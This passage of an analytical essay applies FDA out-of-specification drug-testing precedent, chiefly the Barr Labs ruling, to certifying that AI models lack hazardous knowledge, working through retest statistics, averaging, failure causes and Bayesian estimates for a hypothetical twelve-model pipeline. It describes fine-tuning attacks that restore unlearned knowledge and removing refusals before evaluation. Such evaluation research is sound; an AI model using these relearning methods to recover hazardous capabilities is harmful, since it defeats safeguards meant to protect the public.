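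The court also stopped Barr from distributing 24 products until the company validated how it made them. These products accounted for about 40% of its sales, according to Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Ordered to Cease Distribution of 24 of 58 Products*. The FDA soon built the ruling into its inspection guide. The Tan Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reports that FDA official Paul Vogel told companies at a September 1993 meeting to keep even the results they had invalidated, along with their reasons for invalidating them.

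Graham (2018) drew on thirteen years of inspecting contract laboratories for the British medicines regulator. She wrote in *Out of Specification Guidance* that the most common deficiency was still firms invalidating bad results based on theories without real evidence.

### How many passes outweigh a failure

In the twelve-model example, the relearning test passes 20% of deficient models and 97% of sound ones. Suppose M9 is deficient, and the certifier runs the test up to five more times, stopping at the first pass. M9 then has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing. If the certifier instead requires seven passes in a row, that chance falls to 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000, while a sound model would still pass 81% of the time.

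These percentages leave out the failure that started the retesting. A deficient model is about 27 times as likely to fail as a sound one (80% against 3%), and a sound model is nearly five times as likely to pass as a deficient one (97% against 20%). If M9 was equally likely to be sound or deficient before its first test, the odds after one failure and a run of passes are as follows.

| Retests, all passed | Chance if deficient | Chance if sound | Odds, counting the first failure |
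|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 94% | About even |
| 3 | 0.8% | 91% | 4 to 1 that it is sound |
| 5 | 0.03% | 86% | 100 to 1 that it is sound |
| 7 | 0.001% | 81% | 2,400 to 1 that it is sound |

Two passes roughly cancel one failure, so a certifier that followed Barr's procedure would end up knowing about as much about M9 as it did before testing. Three passes are stronger evidence but still not convincing. These figures support Wolin's rejection of two out of three, but they don't justify drawing the line between five and seven.

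Statisticians have made the same complaint about drug tests. Torbeck (2011), in *Out-of-Specification Sample-Size Confusion*, finds little statistical justification for requiring seven passes and reports that some companies chose nine just so they could say they had improved on Barr. BioPharm International calls the rule completely without scientific foundation. It also says that Wolin required seven passes, but this overstates a footnote that only cites one inspector saying "possibly".

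The FDA does not give a maximum number of retests either. A firm must set its own maximum in a written procedure, based on how much the test method varies, and may not change it after seeing the results. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the last allowed retest, the firm must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. If nobody has found a laboratory error, the retests do not replace the first result, and the people who decide on the batch must consider all the results.

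In the FDA's example, a firm might release a batch with a first result of 89.5% and seven retests close to 99%. The case for release also depends on the batch's clean records, so seven passing retests are not enough on their own. M9 has no such support. Only one other model made with version 2 of the data filter has had a spot-check.

Torbeck also points out a problem with fixing the number in advance. The usual formula for the number of tests needed is

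n = (t_α + t_β)² × S² / d²,

where t_α and t_β depend on the accepted risks of the two possible mistakes, S is the standard deviation of the results and d is the difference that the tests must detect. A result of 89% against a limit of 95% gives d = 6, but a result of 94.4% gives d = 0.6, and the second case needs a hundred times as many tests. So the firm must choose n before it knows the result that determines n.

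The same would happen with M9. With both risks set at 5% and the 4.5-point standard deviation assumed earlier, a score of 41% against a limit of 35% would require about six retests, but a score of 36% would require about 220.

A certifier can avoid this problem by choosing d from its reference models. If scores follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, a sound model that fails 3% of the time must average about 26.5%, which is 8.5 points under the limit. Detecting that difference takes three or four runs. Seven runs are therefore more than enough for the example, though a certifier with a noisier test would need more.

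### When retests share a blind spot

The figure of 1 in 78,000 assumes that the seven retests are independent, each with a 20% chance of missing the knowledge. But a weakness in the test could affect every run in the same way, in which case seven passes would be little better evidence than one.

M9 has already failed once, so a weakness in every run of the test would have hidden its knowledge the first time too. The retests could still share a weakness that the first run did not have. For example, the fine-tuning text in the first run might have matched the format of the unlearning text, which Feng and colleagues found tends to make relearning easier. If a second laboratory then ran all seven retests with text in a different format, every retest could miss knowledge that the first run found.

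Even a 10% chance that the retests share a blind spot, which would let a deficient model pass all of them, reverses the odds in the last row of the table. A deficient model would then have about a 10% chance of passing all seven retests. After one failure and seven passes, M9 would be about three times as likely to be deficient as sound.

In drug testing, the FDA often considers it important that a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, perform some of the retests. This helps if the first analyst pipetted carelessly. A second engineer who runs the same script on a model will get much the same result, so the certifier has to vary the random seeds, the fine-tuning text and its format.

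If retests vary the settings, a certifier under pressure could choose ones that are easier to pass. Some retests should therefore change only the random seeds, and none should use a smaller fine-tuning budget than the original test.

### The average run and the best run

Suppose the certifier runs the test on M9 five more times, with fresh questions each time, and gets 33%, 34%, 31%, 39% and 30%. Together with the first score of 41%, these average 34.7%, just under the 35% limit. Has M9 passed?

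Four passes out of six would not be enough under American drug rules, since Wolin found the same proportion, two-thirds, insufficient. The FDA also does not allow a firm to average the original bad result with its retests. Results of 89%, 90% and 91% average 90%, which is within the limits, but the two retests tend to confirm the first result. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. If some results pass, some fail and all are within the normal variation of the method, the FDA says that the passes are no more likely to be right than the failures, and it advises the firm to treat the average as a failure.

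German inspectors are more lenient. *Handling of OOS Results in Europe* reports that their guidance requires the average to meet the specification, but not every result, if the firm has set limits on the variation in advance. M9 might pass under a similar rule if the certifier had allowed for enough variation.

M9's six-run average of 34.7% would pass only if it were mistakenly held to the 35% limit, which is meant for a single run and leaves room for one run's luck. An average of six runs varies much less, by about 1.8 points, so it needs a lower limit. A limit of about 30% would fail the same 3% of sound models, and M9's average is well over that. With the right limit, an average is a very good way to tell typical sound models from typical deficient ones, which is the best argument for averaging.

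The argument against averaging retest results is that someone misusing a model can fine-tune it ten times and keep the best copy. If the fine-tuned copies average 34.7% with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of ten would score about 41%, and the best of a hundred about 45%.

Whether this matters depends on whether a removal check is more like a potency assay or a test of content uniformity. Averaging makes sense for an assay because of assumptions about the sample, the source of the variation and the patient, but not all of them hold for M9.

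One assumption is that the repeats all test the same thing. M9 meets this better than any drug does because its weights are the same in every copy, whereas a laboratory has to grind tablets together to get a uniform sample.

Another argument is that the results differ only because measurement is imperfect. This is partly true of M9. Luck with the questions is a measurement problem, and a misuser gains nothing from it. But fine-tuning with a lucky seed produces a copy of the model that knows more than the others. The certifier kept the fine-tuned copy that scored 41%, so it can tell the two apart by asking that copy 500 fresh questions, much as the FDA lets a chemist reinject a retained solution to check whether the instrument was at fault. If the copy scores about 41% again, a fine-tuning run really did produce a copy with that much knowledge, and weaker copies from later runs do not change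 this.

Averaging repeated assays of a drug works because the patient is affected by the drug's true strength, which stays the same however many times a chemist measures it. But when someone misuses a model, the fine-tuning run is itself part of the harm, and they can repeat it and choose which result to use.

The uniformity test therefore seems the closer match, with fine-tuning runs in place of tablets. The other fifty tablets did not help a patient who took the one with 64.8% of its codeine. Likewise, a misuser needs only one copy in which fine-tuning restores the hazardous knowledge, even if the other runs fail.

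The comparison with tablets is imperfect, because a weak tablet is in the bottle whether or not anybody tests it, whereas a dangerous copy of a model exists only if someone with access to the weights makes it. Outsiders can't make one from M9, which runs on its developer's servers, unless the developer offers fine-tuning as a service or somebody steals the weights. Anybody can make one from M11, whose weights are public. The simpler choice is to judge hosted and public models alike by the best run, since the certificate describes what is in the weights and a developer can publish a hosted model later, though a certifier could argue for using averages on hosted models.

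### Why the number of tries needs a limit

Developers can reply, with good reason, that if one bad run is enough to fail a model and the certifier can run the test as often as it likes, every model will eventually fail. A sound model fails 3% of runs, so it has about an even chance of failing at least once in 23 runs and a 95% chance in 100. Failing a model on any single bad run, with no limit on the number of runs, is as uninformative as testing into compliance, because whoever decides when to stop also decides the result.

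The Pharmacopeia's uniformity test at the time of the Barr case used a small sample and treated a mildly bad tablet differently from a very bad one. The laboratory first tested ten tablets. The batch passed if every tablet was between 85% and 115% of the labelled dose and the standard deviation was no more than 6. If one tablet was between 75% and 85%, or between 115% and 125%, or if the standard deviation was too high, the laboratory tested twenty more. If a tablet fell outside 75% to 125%, the firm could not release the batch unless it could establish with certainty a reason to reject that tablet's result.

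A certifier can do something similar for models. It would publish a plan before it issues any certificates, with an inner limit of 35%, an outer limit of 40% and a maximum of seven retests. For a model that scores over 35%, the plan would work like this:

1. The certifier looks for a test error. If it documents one, it discards the run and tests again.
2. If it finds no error and the score is over 40%, the model fails without a retest. On the assumptions above, a sound model would score this high only about once in 700 runs.
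3. If the score is between the two limits, the certifier runs the test seven more times with new seeds and fresh questions. At least three of the runs use the original recipe, and the others vary the text and its format without reducing the budget.
4. The model keeps its certificate only if all seven scores are 35% or lower. One more score over the limit confirms the failure.
5. The certifier publishes every score, including the first, and does not average them to reach a decision.
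6. Any later tests serve only to find the cause. The FDA likewise puts no limit on testing a batch after the firm has rejected it.

This plan judges the retests by the worst score, which addresses the concern about misusers, and stops after seven, which addresses the developers' objection. The retests clear about 80% of sound models that fail the first test, so the plan wrongly fails only about 0.6% of sound models, compared with 3% without retests. It does not catch the 20% of deficient models that pass the first test, because it retests only models that fail.

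To catch deficient models, the certifier would have to test every model several times from the start. If it tests each model eight times and compares the highest score with the limit, it has to raise the limit to about 38.5% to keep the share of sound models that fail at 3%. If the runs are independent and a deficient model averages 38.8%, as the 80% detection rate implies, this would catch more than 99% of deficient models. Eight runs take eight times as much computing as one, which is hard to justify for every hosted model but looks worthwhile for a model like M11, because its developer can't take the weights back.

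A misuser may be able to afford far more than eight tries. Fine-tuning Maiwald and colleagues' protein models cost 80 dollars per attempt, so fifty attempts would cost 4,000 dollars. Fine-tuning a large chatbot costs more, but the certificate should still state how many attempts it covers and how large each one may be.

A strict plan can also discourage testing. Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented* reports that after the Barr ruling, Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that firms might cut back on optional tests for fear that inspectors would misinterpret the results. Developers might likewise stop running their own relearning tests. A certifier can reduce this risk by not counting a developer's exploratory runs as failures. But it should then require the developer to hand over the results of every run, or the developer could run the test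 fifty times and show only the lowest scores.

M9's first score of 41% is over this plan's outer limit, but a certifier can't add an outer limit after the test. If it had announced only the seven retests and the 35% limit, the 39% in the fourth retest would confirm the failure. The certifier could then skip the remaining retests, because no score in them could restore M9's certificate, and use its computing to find out why the knowledge is there.

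## Causes confined to one model and causes shared across the pipeline

If the retests confirm M9's failure, the certifier knows that one model has the hazardous knowledge, but not how it got there or whether the developer's other models have it too. Some people will say these questions hardly matter, because one failure is enough to discredit the whole certificate.

### Does one failure refute the certificate?

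Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The certifier promised that every model from this pipeline would lack the hazardous knowledge.
2. The developer made M9 with this pipeline.
3. M9 has the knowledge.
4. So the promise was false.

The argument is valid because one exception disproves a claim about every model. Anyone defending the certificate therefore has to reject a premise other than the third, which the retests have settled.

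The usual reply rejects the first premise. A certifier that approves a process is predicting how models made that way will turn out, so it can reasonably promise that failures will be rare, but not that none will occur. Drug regulation takes the same approach. In the Barr case, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey agreed with the government that a manufacturing process needs revising if 10% or more of the batches in its validation study fail. Judge Wolin added in a footnote that a study with one failed batch therefore needs more than ten batches. Under this rule, one failed batch in thirty is evidence against the process but not enough to require revising it.

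This reply is only fair if the certifier named a failure rate in advance. A certifier that promised only that the pipeline "reliably" removes hazardous knowledge could explain away any number of failures. The 10% figure is probably also too generous for models. Drug makers must reject a batch that fails, so most failed batches never leave the factory. M9 had passed its developer's release tests, and customers were already using it.

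The developer could reject the second premise instead. If an engineer forgot to run one data source through the filter, the developer didn't follow the certified procedure when making M9, so M9's failure is no evidence about the procedure. The New Jersey court accepted a version of this argument when it let firms omit a batch from a validation study if they had rejected the batch solely because of an operator's mistake, though they had to document the reason for every omission. The argument works less well for a removal pipeline because the pipeline includes the release tests, which should have caught the knowledge that the engineer's mistake let into M9.

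If the certifier issued a certificate for M9 itself, the argument succeeds, because it made a wrong claim about one set of weights.

The reply about rare failures is also weak because it treats each failure as independent. If version 2 of the filter lets a dangerous topic through, it does so for all seven models that used it, and M9 is the one the certifier happened to catch. The certifier can't rely on a low failure rate until it knows what caused M9's failure.

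### Counterexamples to a formal guarantee

Certified unlearning is a mathematical guarantee that covers every possible forget set, so a failure on one forget set refutes it. A single bad model doesn't establish such a failure, because the guarantee only limits how probable each outcome is. Suppose an algorithm has ε = 1 and δ = 0, and models retrained without the forget set reproduce a certain passage in 2% of runs. The guarantee then allows unlearned models to reproduce it in at most e × 2%, or about 5.4%, of runs. One unlearned model that reproduces the passage is consistent with that limit. If 60 out of 100 do, the guarantee is almost certainly false, even if the algorithm works on every other forget set.

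In a July 2026 audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues used successful guesses about the unlearned data to calculate a minimum for ε. In their image experiments, they set aside 4,500 training images, a tenth of the total. In each run, they trained a small network on all the other images plus a random half of the 4,500, then made it unlearn that half. They calculated each minimum with 95% confidence.

The two algorithms with valid proofs passed. For one of them, model clipping, the audit's minimum for ε was about 0 at every setting, even where the guarantee was as loose as ε = 100,000. The audit didn't contradict the guarantee, but it couldn't have confirmed it, because a minimum of 0 is consistent with any ε.

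The method with the highest minimum, 142.5, also has a proof. The proof assumes that the training objective is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training can get stuck. A neural network's objective is not convex. The theorem is still valid, but the audit showed that its guarantee does not extend to this network, so a certifier has to check a proof's conditions as well as its mathematics. The results also varied with the data. A method that runs training in reverse on the forget set had a minimum of about 80 on the images but only 0.17 on Shakespeare's text.

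### The duty to look beyond the bad batch

21 CFR 211.192 requires drug makers to investigate bad results. The investigation "shall extend to other batches of the same drug product" and to other products that may be associated with the failure.

Judge Wolin set out what a drug firm should examine for each kind of cause. After a process error, such as a wrong mixing time, it should examine other batches of the same drug and other drugs it makes by similar procedures. After an operator error, it should examine whatever else that worker or machine may have handled. The firm's report has to list the batches and products that the problem may have affected, the results of investigating them and any corrections.

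"Similar procedures" could include filters for different subjects, so a developer that built its chemistry filter the same way as its biology filter would have to check both. Developers also reuse filters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI took the filters for gpt-oss from GPT-4o, an earlier model. Under the drug rule, a fault in those filters would require investigating both models. Other companies' products can be affected too. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that when many applications depend on a few base models, a flaw in one base model can cause correlated failures across all of them.

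Operator errors may spread further in software than in a factory, where a worker who forgets an ingredient ruins one batch. An engineer who types the wrong folder name into a script can ruin every run that uses the script until somebody notices.

This duty still applies after the firm rejects the bad batch, because rejection removes that batch's tablets but not the cause. Without this duty, a firm could also reject one batch to avoid questions about twenty others.

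M9's developer has the same incentive. It could offer to retire M9 in return for closing the case, and it would lose little by doing so if it was about to replace M9 anyway. The certifier should refuse the offer, because if the fault is in version 2 of the filter, six other models may still have it, and so may every future model.

### Six possible causes

Suppose the developer's production records add these details about the twelve models:

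- Version 1 of the filter discards every document that its keyword list catches. Version 2 uses the same list but adds a classifier, which puts back documents that look harmless.
- All twelve models went through the same unlearning step after pretraining, the long first stage of training.
- M9, M11 and M12 are the largest models.
- After unlearning, the developer fine-tuned M9 and M10 on the same collection of medical texts.
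- One engineer prepared the data for M8 and M9 with the same script.

Each possible cause then puts a different group of models under suspicion.

| Possible cause | Kind of error | Models under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier puts back documents on a dangerous topic | Process | M6–M12 |
| The keyword list misses a dangerous topic | Process | All twelve |
| Unlearning hides knowledge without erasing it | Process | All twelve, if the filter missed anything |
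| Large models work out what the filter removed | Process | M9, M11, M12 |
| The medical texts contain hazardous material | Process or operator | M9, M10 |
| The engineer's script skipped a data source | Operator | M8, M9 |

The medical texts result from a process error if the written procedure doesn't require anyone to filter later training data, and from an operator error if it does but somebody forgot.

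More than one of these causes probably applies. If the model learned the hazardous knowledge during pretraining, the unlearning step must also have failed to remove it. The unlearning step could have worked only if the model learned the knowledge afterwards from the medical texts.

If the random seed can decide whether a model keeps the hazardous knowledge, every model from the pipeline ran the same risk. The table therefore leaves out an unlucky seed as a cause confined to one model. The FDA similarly includes substantial variation from a manufacturing step among the flaws that can require a firm to redesign its process.

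### Gaps in the filter

The strongest evidence that filtering can work comes from O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models held up against 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on threat-related biology. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens of text, with and without filtering. To build the keyword list, they had another language model extract terms from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. They used the same documents for the fine-tuning attack, so the experiment tested topics that the list covered. If a keyword list has no terms for a topic, documents on it enter the training set without reaching the classifier.

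Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering a whole field of science out of the training data can give lasting protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. They also say that the many languages of internet text make filtering harder. For example, an English keyword list would miss a Russian paper on the same subject.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss had much less effect. The company reused the GPT-4o filters and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests but was trained without the same cuts to its biology data. They first trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not distort the scores. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two models did about equally well.

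OpenAI's weak result is credible, since a developer has little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own safeguard. It is limited evidence against filtering in general, though, because important facts usually appear in more than one document, so halving a dataset can leave them in the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter, by contrast, removed everything it caught. OpenAI's result is an example of a process error, because the company apparently carried out its plan correctly and the plan didn't work. Any other model it trained on the same data would also be suspect.

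The certifier can look for a missed topic in the scores it already has for M9. Suppose its 500 questions cover five topics equally. A model that answers 75 of the 100 questions on one topic correctly and guesses on the other 400 will average 75 + 100 = 175 correct answers, which is exactly the acceptance limit, so it would pass about half the time. M6 could have passed this way while knowing a good deal about one dangerous topic. M9 had 205 correct answers. If it knew only one topic, it would have needed a perfect score on that topic and some luck with the others, so its knowledge probably covers at least two. If M6 and M9 both did unusually well on the same topic, the filter is the likely cause, and M6's pass should no longer be treated as reassuring.

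### Unlearning that only hides knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals. At first, it worked about as well as filtering. They then fine-tuned both kinds of model on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles, with none of the threat-related documents. The circuit-breaking models quickly recovered the hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Adding a second method, which trains the model against simulated attempts to bring the knowledge out, did not prevent the recovery.

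Other unlearning methods do no better. O'Brien and colleagues cite nine papers for the finding that fine-tuning can undo existing safeguards, and none of the eleven methods that Ataee and Triantafillou compared succeeded. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities without removing them. If this is right, the weakness comes from the approach of adjusting a finished model, and careful engineering at one company won't fix it.

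The certifier should therefore assume that the unlearning step is weak in all twelve models, so the developer can't count on it to make up for a gap in the filter. The models where the filter worked may not be deficient, because they may have had no hazardous knowledge to hide.

The certifier can test this by fine-tuning a copy of M9 on harmless text and asking the questions again. If the score rises sharply, the knowledge was already in the weights, because the harmless text could not have taught it.

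The developer's logs may contain more evidence, such as how often its models needed extra rounds of unlearning before they passed their release tests. The New Jersey court considered a similar practice called remixing, in which a factory stirs an uneven blend of ingredients again until it passes. Wolin accepted occasional remixing but found that frequent remixing casts doubt on the whole process, including the batches that passed without trouble. If the developer's models routinely needed extra rounds, the certifier should be suspicious of the passes as well.

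### Larger models

A larger model may infer what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models can infer general facts from information scattered through their training data. They say it is still unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge from documents that a filter correctly let through, or whether larger models need stricter filtering.

The direct evidence so far is encouraging. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing individual tokens while keeping the rest of the document became more effective as the models grew, and that it withstood fine-tuning attacks. But the team warns that the trend might reverse, because a large enough model could learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses, and it calls for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. The gpt-oss model is far larger than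 the ones in the filtering experiments, but its result doesn't settle this because its filter was also much weaker.

A gap in the filter and M9's size may both have contributed to its failure, which makes their effects hard to separate. A small model might learn nothing from ten stray documents that teach a large one a great deal. To separate them, the developer could train a small model on exactly the data that M9 had. If the small model also fails the relearning test, size is not needed to explain M9's failure. If it passes, size may be part of the cause, and M11 and M12 become the models most likely to have the same problem.

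### Medical texts and mishandled runs

The medical texts may have caused M9's failure because they contain hazardous material. They may also be harmless and have restored knowledge that the unlearning step had hidden, as WikiText did in the circuit-breaking experiment. The certifier can tell which happened by fine-tuning its clean reference model on the same texts. If the reference model then fails the relearning test, the texts probably contain hazardous material. If it passes, they probably only restored knowledge that was already in M9.

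This test can mislead. To protect their models further, O'Brien and colleagues trained them on deliberately false documents about biological threats. For the filtered models, this often raised scores on threat-related questions, although the documents should not have taught them any correct answers. The team suspects that biological-sounding text made the models better at exploiting clues in the multiple-choice options. A certifier that sees a modest rise should therefore check the texts before calling them contaminated.

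Mishandled runs are easier to investigate because they leave records. A filter tends to catch a fairly steady share of ordinary web text. The keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 8.4% of the documents for the main part of pretraining and 9.4% for the final phase. If the log for M9 shows that the filter caught 8% of the documents from most sources and none from one large source, somebody probably forgot to run it there. The certifier should then check M8 too, since the same engineer used the same script for both.

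### Telling the causes apart

Drug makers test the mixed powder before they press it into tablets. Judge Wolin considered this necessary because tests on finished tablets are limited. A manufacturer that skips the test can't do it later, but AI developers usually save copies of a model during training. The certifier can ask for the copies of M9 saved after pretraining and after unlearning, and run the relearning test on both. If the first copy has the knowledge, the fault lies in the filter, the script or the size of the model, and the unlearning step failed to remove it. If both copies lack the knowledge and the finished M9 has it, the medical texts introduced it.

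The certifier can also test the models that it has not yet checked. Each cause predicts a different pattern of results.

| Main cause | M7 | M8 | M10 | M11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the filter | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Model size | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Medical texts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The engineer's script | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

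Real results may be harder to interpret, because the test misses one deficient model in five and several causes may be involved. The certifier should run the test on each model more than once and start with M11, because its weights are public and either a gap in the filter or an effect of model size would put it at risk.

If all four models pass repeatedly, the cause is probably confined to M9, though somebody still has to identify it. If nobody can, the Barr ruling provides a default. It allowed firms to leave a bad result out of a validation study only if an investigation had traced it to a mistake by an analyst or operator, so an unexplained result stayed in however well the retests had gone. Similarly, the certifier should count M9's failure against version 2 of the filter until the developer documents a cause that affects only M9.

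The developer holds the logs, the saved copies and the training data, so it is in a better position than anyone else to find the real cause, even though it may call this approach unfair to M6, which passed, and to five models that nobody has tested.

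## How far one failure should lower confidence in the pipeline

It may take weeks to find out why M9 failed, and people will go on using the developer's other models in the meantime. The certifier therefore has to estimate how likely the pipeline is to be defective before the cause is known, and decide whether that is likely enough to suspend every model the pipeline produced.

### One failure in four checks

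One of the four models the certifier has checked failed, an observed failure rate of 25%, but four checks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The exact 95% interval, the range of rates this result doesn't rule out, runs from 0.6% to 81%. Four checks would produce at least one failure only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.6%, and would produce one or no failures equally rarely if it were 81%.

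Passes build confidence slowly too. If 10% of a pipeline's models failed, it would still produce 28 straight passes 5.2% of the time and 29 straight passes 4.7% of the time. It therefore takes 29 straight passes to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, or 45 passes if there has been one failure. M9's developer has made only twelve models. Even if all twelve had passed, the certifier could only have concluded with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 22%.

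These calculations use only the count. The certifier also knows what it found when it inspected the pipeline before issuing the certificate, how often its test gives a wrong result, and which version of the filter each model went through. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, can take all of this into account.

### The odds after M9

Suppose that after its inspection, the certifier thought there was a 10% chance that the pipeline was defective. Even a sound pipeline produces a deficient model 2% of the time, and a defective one does so 60% of the time. The test catches 80% of deficient models and wrongly fails 3% of non-deficient ones. All of these figures are invented.

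The chance that a model passes its check is then

- 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.955 if the pipeline is sound;
- 0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.508 if it is defective.

Bayes' theorem is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance that the pipeline is defective is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its probability if the pipeline is defective, divided by its probability if it is sound. A pass multiplies them by 0.508/0.955 = 0.532. After M2, M4 and M6 passed, the odds were 0.111 × 0.532³ = 0.0167, so the chance of a defective pipeline before M9's check was 1.6%.

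A failure has a probability of 0.492 under a defective pipeline and 0.045 under a sound one, so it multiplies the odds that the pipeline is defective by 10.8, to 0.181, or a 15% chance. If retests then confirm that M9 is deficient, the factor rises to 0.60/0.02 = 30, and the odds become 0.50, or a 33% chance. The factor is larger because confirmation rules out false alarms, which make up nearly two-thirds of the failures under a sound pipeline.

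The calculation so far has counted all three passes, but M2 and M4 went through version 1 of the filter. If the defect is in version 2, their passes are no evidence against it.

| Evidence | All three passes count | Only M6's pass counts |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection only | 10% | 10% |
| After the passes | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| After M9's unconfirmed failure | 15% | 39% |
| After M9's confirmed failure | 33% | 64% |

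The second column of results is the better guide to version 2. Judge Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled that a validation study based on past production should cover only batches made by the process under study, and he specifically excluded batches made by a superseded process. A developer that counted M2 and M4 in version 2's favour would be relying on the kind of evidence he excluded.

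That treatment is a little too strict, though, because the two versions share a keyword list and an unlearning step, and a fault in either would affect both versions. The certifier can split its 10% into a 5% chance of a defect that both versions share and a 5% chance of one confined to version 2. After M9's confirmed failure, these rise to 12% and 41%, for a 53% chance of some defect. An unchecked version 2 model, such as M11, then has about a 33% chance of being deficient, and an unchecked version 1 model, such as M1, has about a 9% chance.

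### Changing the assumptions

The second digit of any of these numbers deserves little weight. The next table gives the chance that the pipeline is defective after M9's confirmed failure, for different starting points. The last three columns each assume a different rate at which a defective pipeline produces deficient models.

| Chance before any check | Passes counted | 30% deficient | 60% deficient | 90% deficient |
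|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 1% | M6 only | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| 10% | All three | 44% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | M6 only | 56% | 64% | 59% |
| 30% | All three | 75% | 66% | 32% |
| 30% | M6 only | 83% | 87% | 85% |

The assumed 60% matters very little if only M6's pass counts. It matters more if all three passes count, and assuming a more severe defect can then unexpectedly lower the estimated probability that the pipeline is defective. A pipeline that ruins 90% of its models would hardly ever produce three that pass, so the passes are strong evidence against a severe defect but weak evidence against a mild one.

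The starting probability that version 2 of the pipeline is defective matters most. A certifier that started at 1% would still think the pipeline is probably sound after M9's failure, while one that started at 30% would be nearly certain that it is defective. No certifier should start at zero, because then no number of failed models could raise the probability.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that sound pipelines produce deficient models 2% of the time. A single failure is much stronger evidence of an unsound pipeline when sound pipelines rarely produce deficient models. With only M6's pass counting and a 10% starting chance that the pipeline is unsound, the 64% result falls to 42% if the rate is 5% and rises to 88% if it is 0.5%.

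In every row, M9's failure is worse news if only M6's pass counts. Counted that way, a confirmed failure leaves at least a 10% chance that version 2 is defective, even for a certifier who started at 1%.

### The ten-percent rule

Wolin relied on testimony from Barr's own statistician, Sanford Bolton, for his view that a batch failure rate of 10% or more shows that a process needs revising. The government calculated failure rates of 2.0% to 44.4% for 31 of Barr's products. Wolin would not rely on these figures alone, because the government had counted every bad test result as a failed batch, but he admitted that the frequency of bad results concerned him.

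It makes sense to be careful about what counts as a failure. According to BioPharm International, if a drug's limits lie two standard deviations from the average, chance alone will reject 5% of results. In the example, a sound pipeline fails 4.5% of its checks, and false alarms make up about 3 points of that. If a ten-percent rule counted unconfirmed failures, sound pipelines would use up nearly half its allowance.

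Even when it counts only confirmed failures, the rule works badly on four models. M9 alone puts the rate at 25%, well over the 10% limit, but a sound pipeline would have at least one confirmed failure in four checks about 6% of the time. Missing a bad pipeline is more worrying. A pipeline that makes one deficient model in five, twice what the rule allows, would get through four checks without a confirmed failure about half the time. With thirty checks, it would stay under the limit only about 12% of the time.

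Wolin had the same difficulty with small numbers. Barr argued that statistics could validate a process from very few batches, but Bolton would not vouch for a study of five, and Wolin ruled that five were not enough. He told firms to aim for twenty to thirty. He declined to set a fixed minimum, partly because that would have prevented firms from using past production to validate drugs they seldom make. A firm with fewer batches had to support its study with statistical or other evidence. AI developers, who may make a few large models a year, will nearly always be in that position.

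His rule against dropping unexplained failures matters more for short records than for long ones. Dropping the only failure from a record of thirty batches lowers the failure rate from 3% to zero, but dropping M9 from a record of four lowers it from 25% to zero. If M6's pass is the only one that counts, leaving out even an unconfirmed failure would cut the estimated chance that the pipeline is defective from 39% to 5.6%. The developer would raise confidence in the pipeline more by explaining away M9 than by making several good models.

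Wolin thought frequent rework cast doubt on the batches that passed. The same concern applies when the unlearning step is repeated until a model passes its release tests, because this may fit the model to the tests without removing the knowledge. Suppose the certifier's relearning test resembles the release tests, and rework has cut the share of deficient models that the relearning test catches from 80% to 40%. Passes are then much weaker evidence. After M9's confirmed failure, the chance that the pipeline is defective is 61% if all three passes count, up from 33%, and 72% if only M6's pass counts.

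### Getting more from twelve models

For new products, drug makers can validate a process with as few as three consecutive batches, made under closely controlled conditions and tested intensively at each step. Wolin required more batches when a firm relied on past production because those batches had been tested less closely. A developer with only a few models can likewise make up for the small number by testing each model and its saved copies more thoroughly.

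The certifier can use the scores as well as the verdicts. Wolin noted that the FDA's guideline on process validation preferred specific test results to a bare pass or fail. The earlier example assumed that single-run scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, and that sound models average about 26.5% and deficient ones 38.8%. If M6 scored 27%, a sound model would be about 31 times as likely as a deficient one to get that score. A score of 34% would also be a pass, but a deficient model is more than twice as likely as a sound one to get it. A certifier that records only "pass" would treat these two results the same.

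M9's score of 41% should lower confidence more than the failure alone. A score of 41% is about 160 times as likely from a deficient model as from a sound one, while a failure of any size is 27 times as likely. After the unconfirmed failure, using the score raises the chance that the pipeline is defective from 15% to 28%, or from 39% to 58% if only M6's pass counts. The 160 figure depends on how well the bell curve fits unusually high scores, and the certifier would need many runs on sound reference models to check this.

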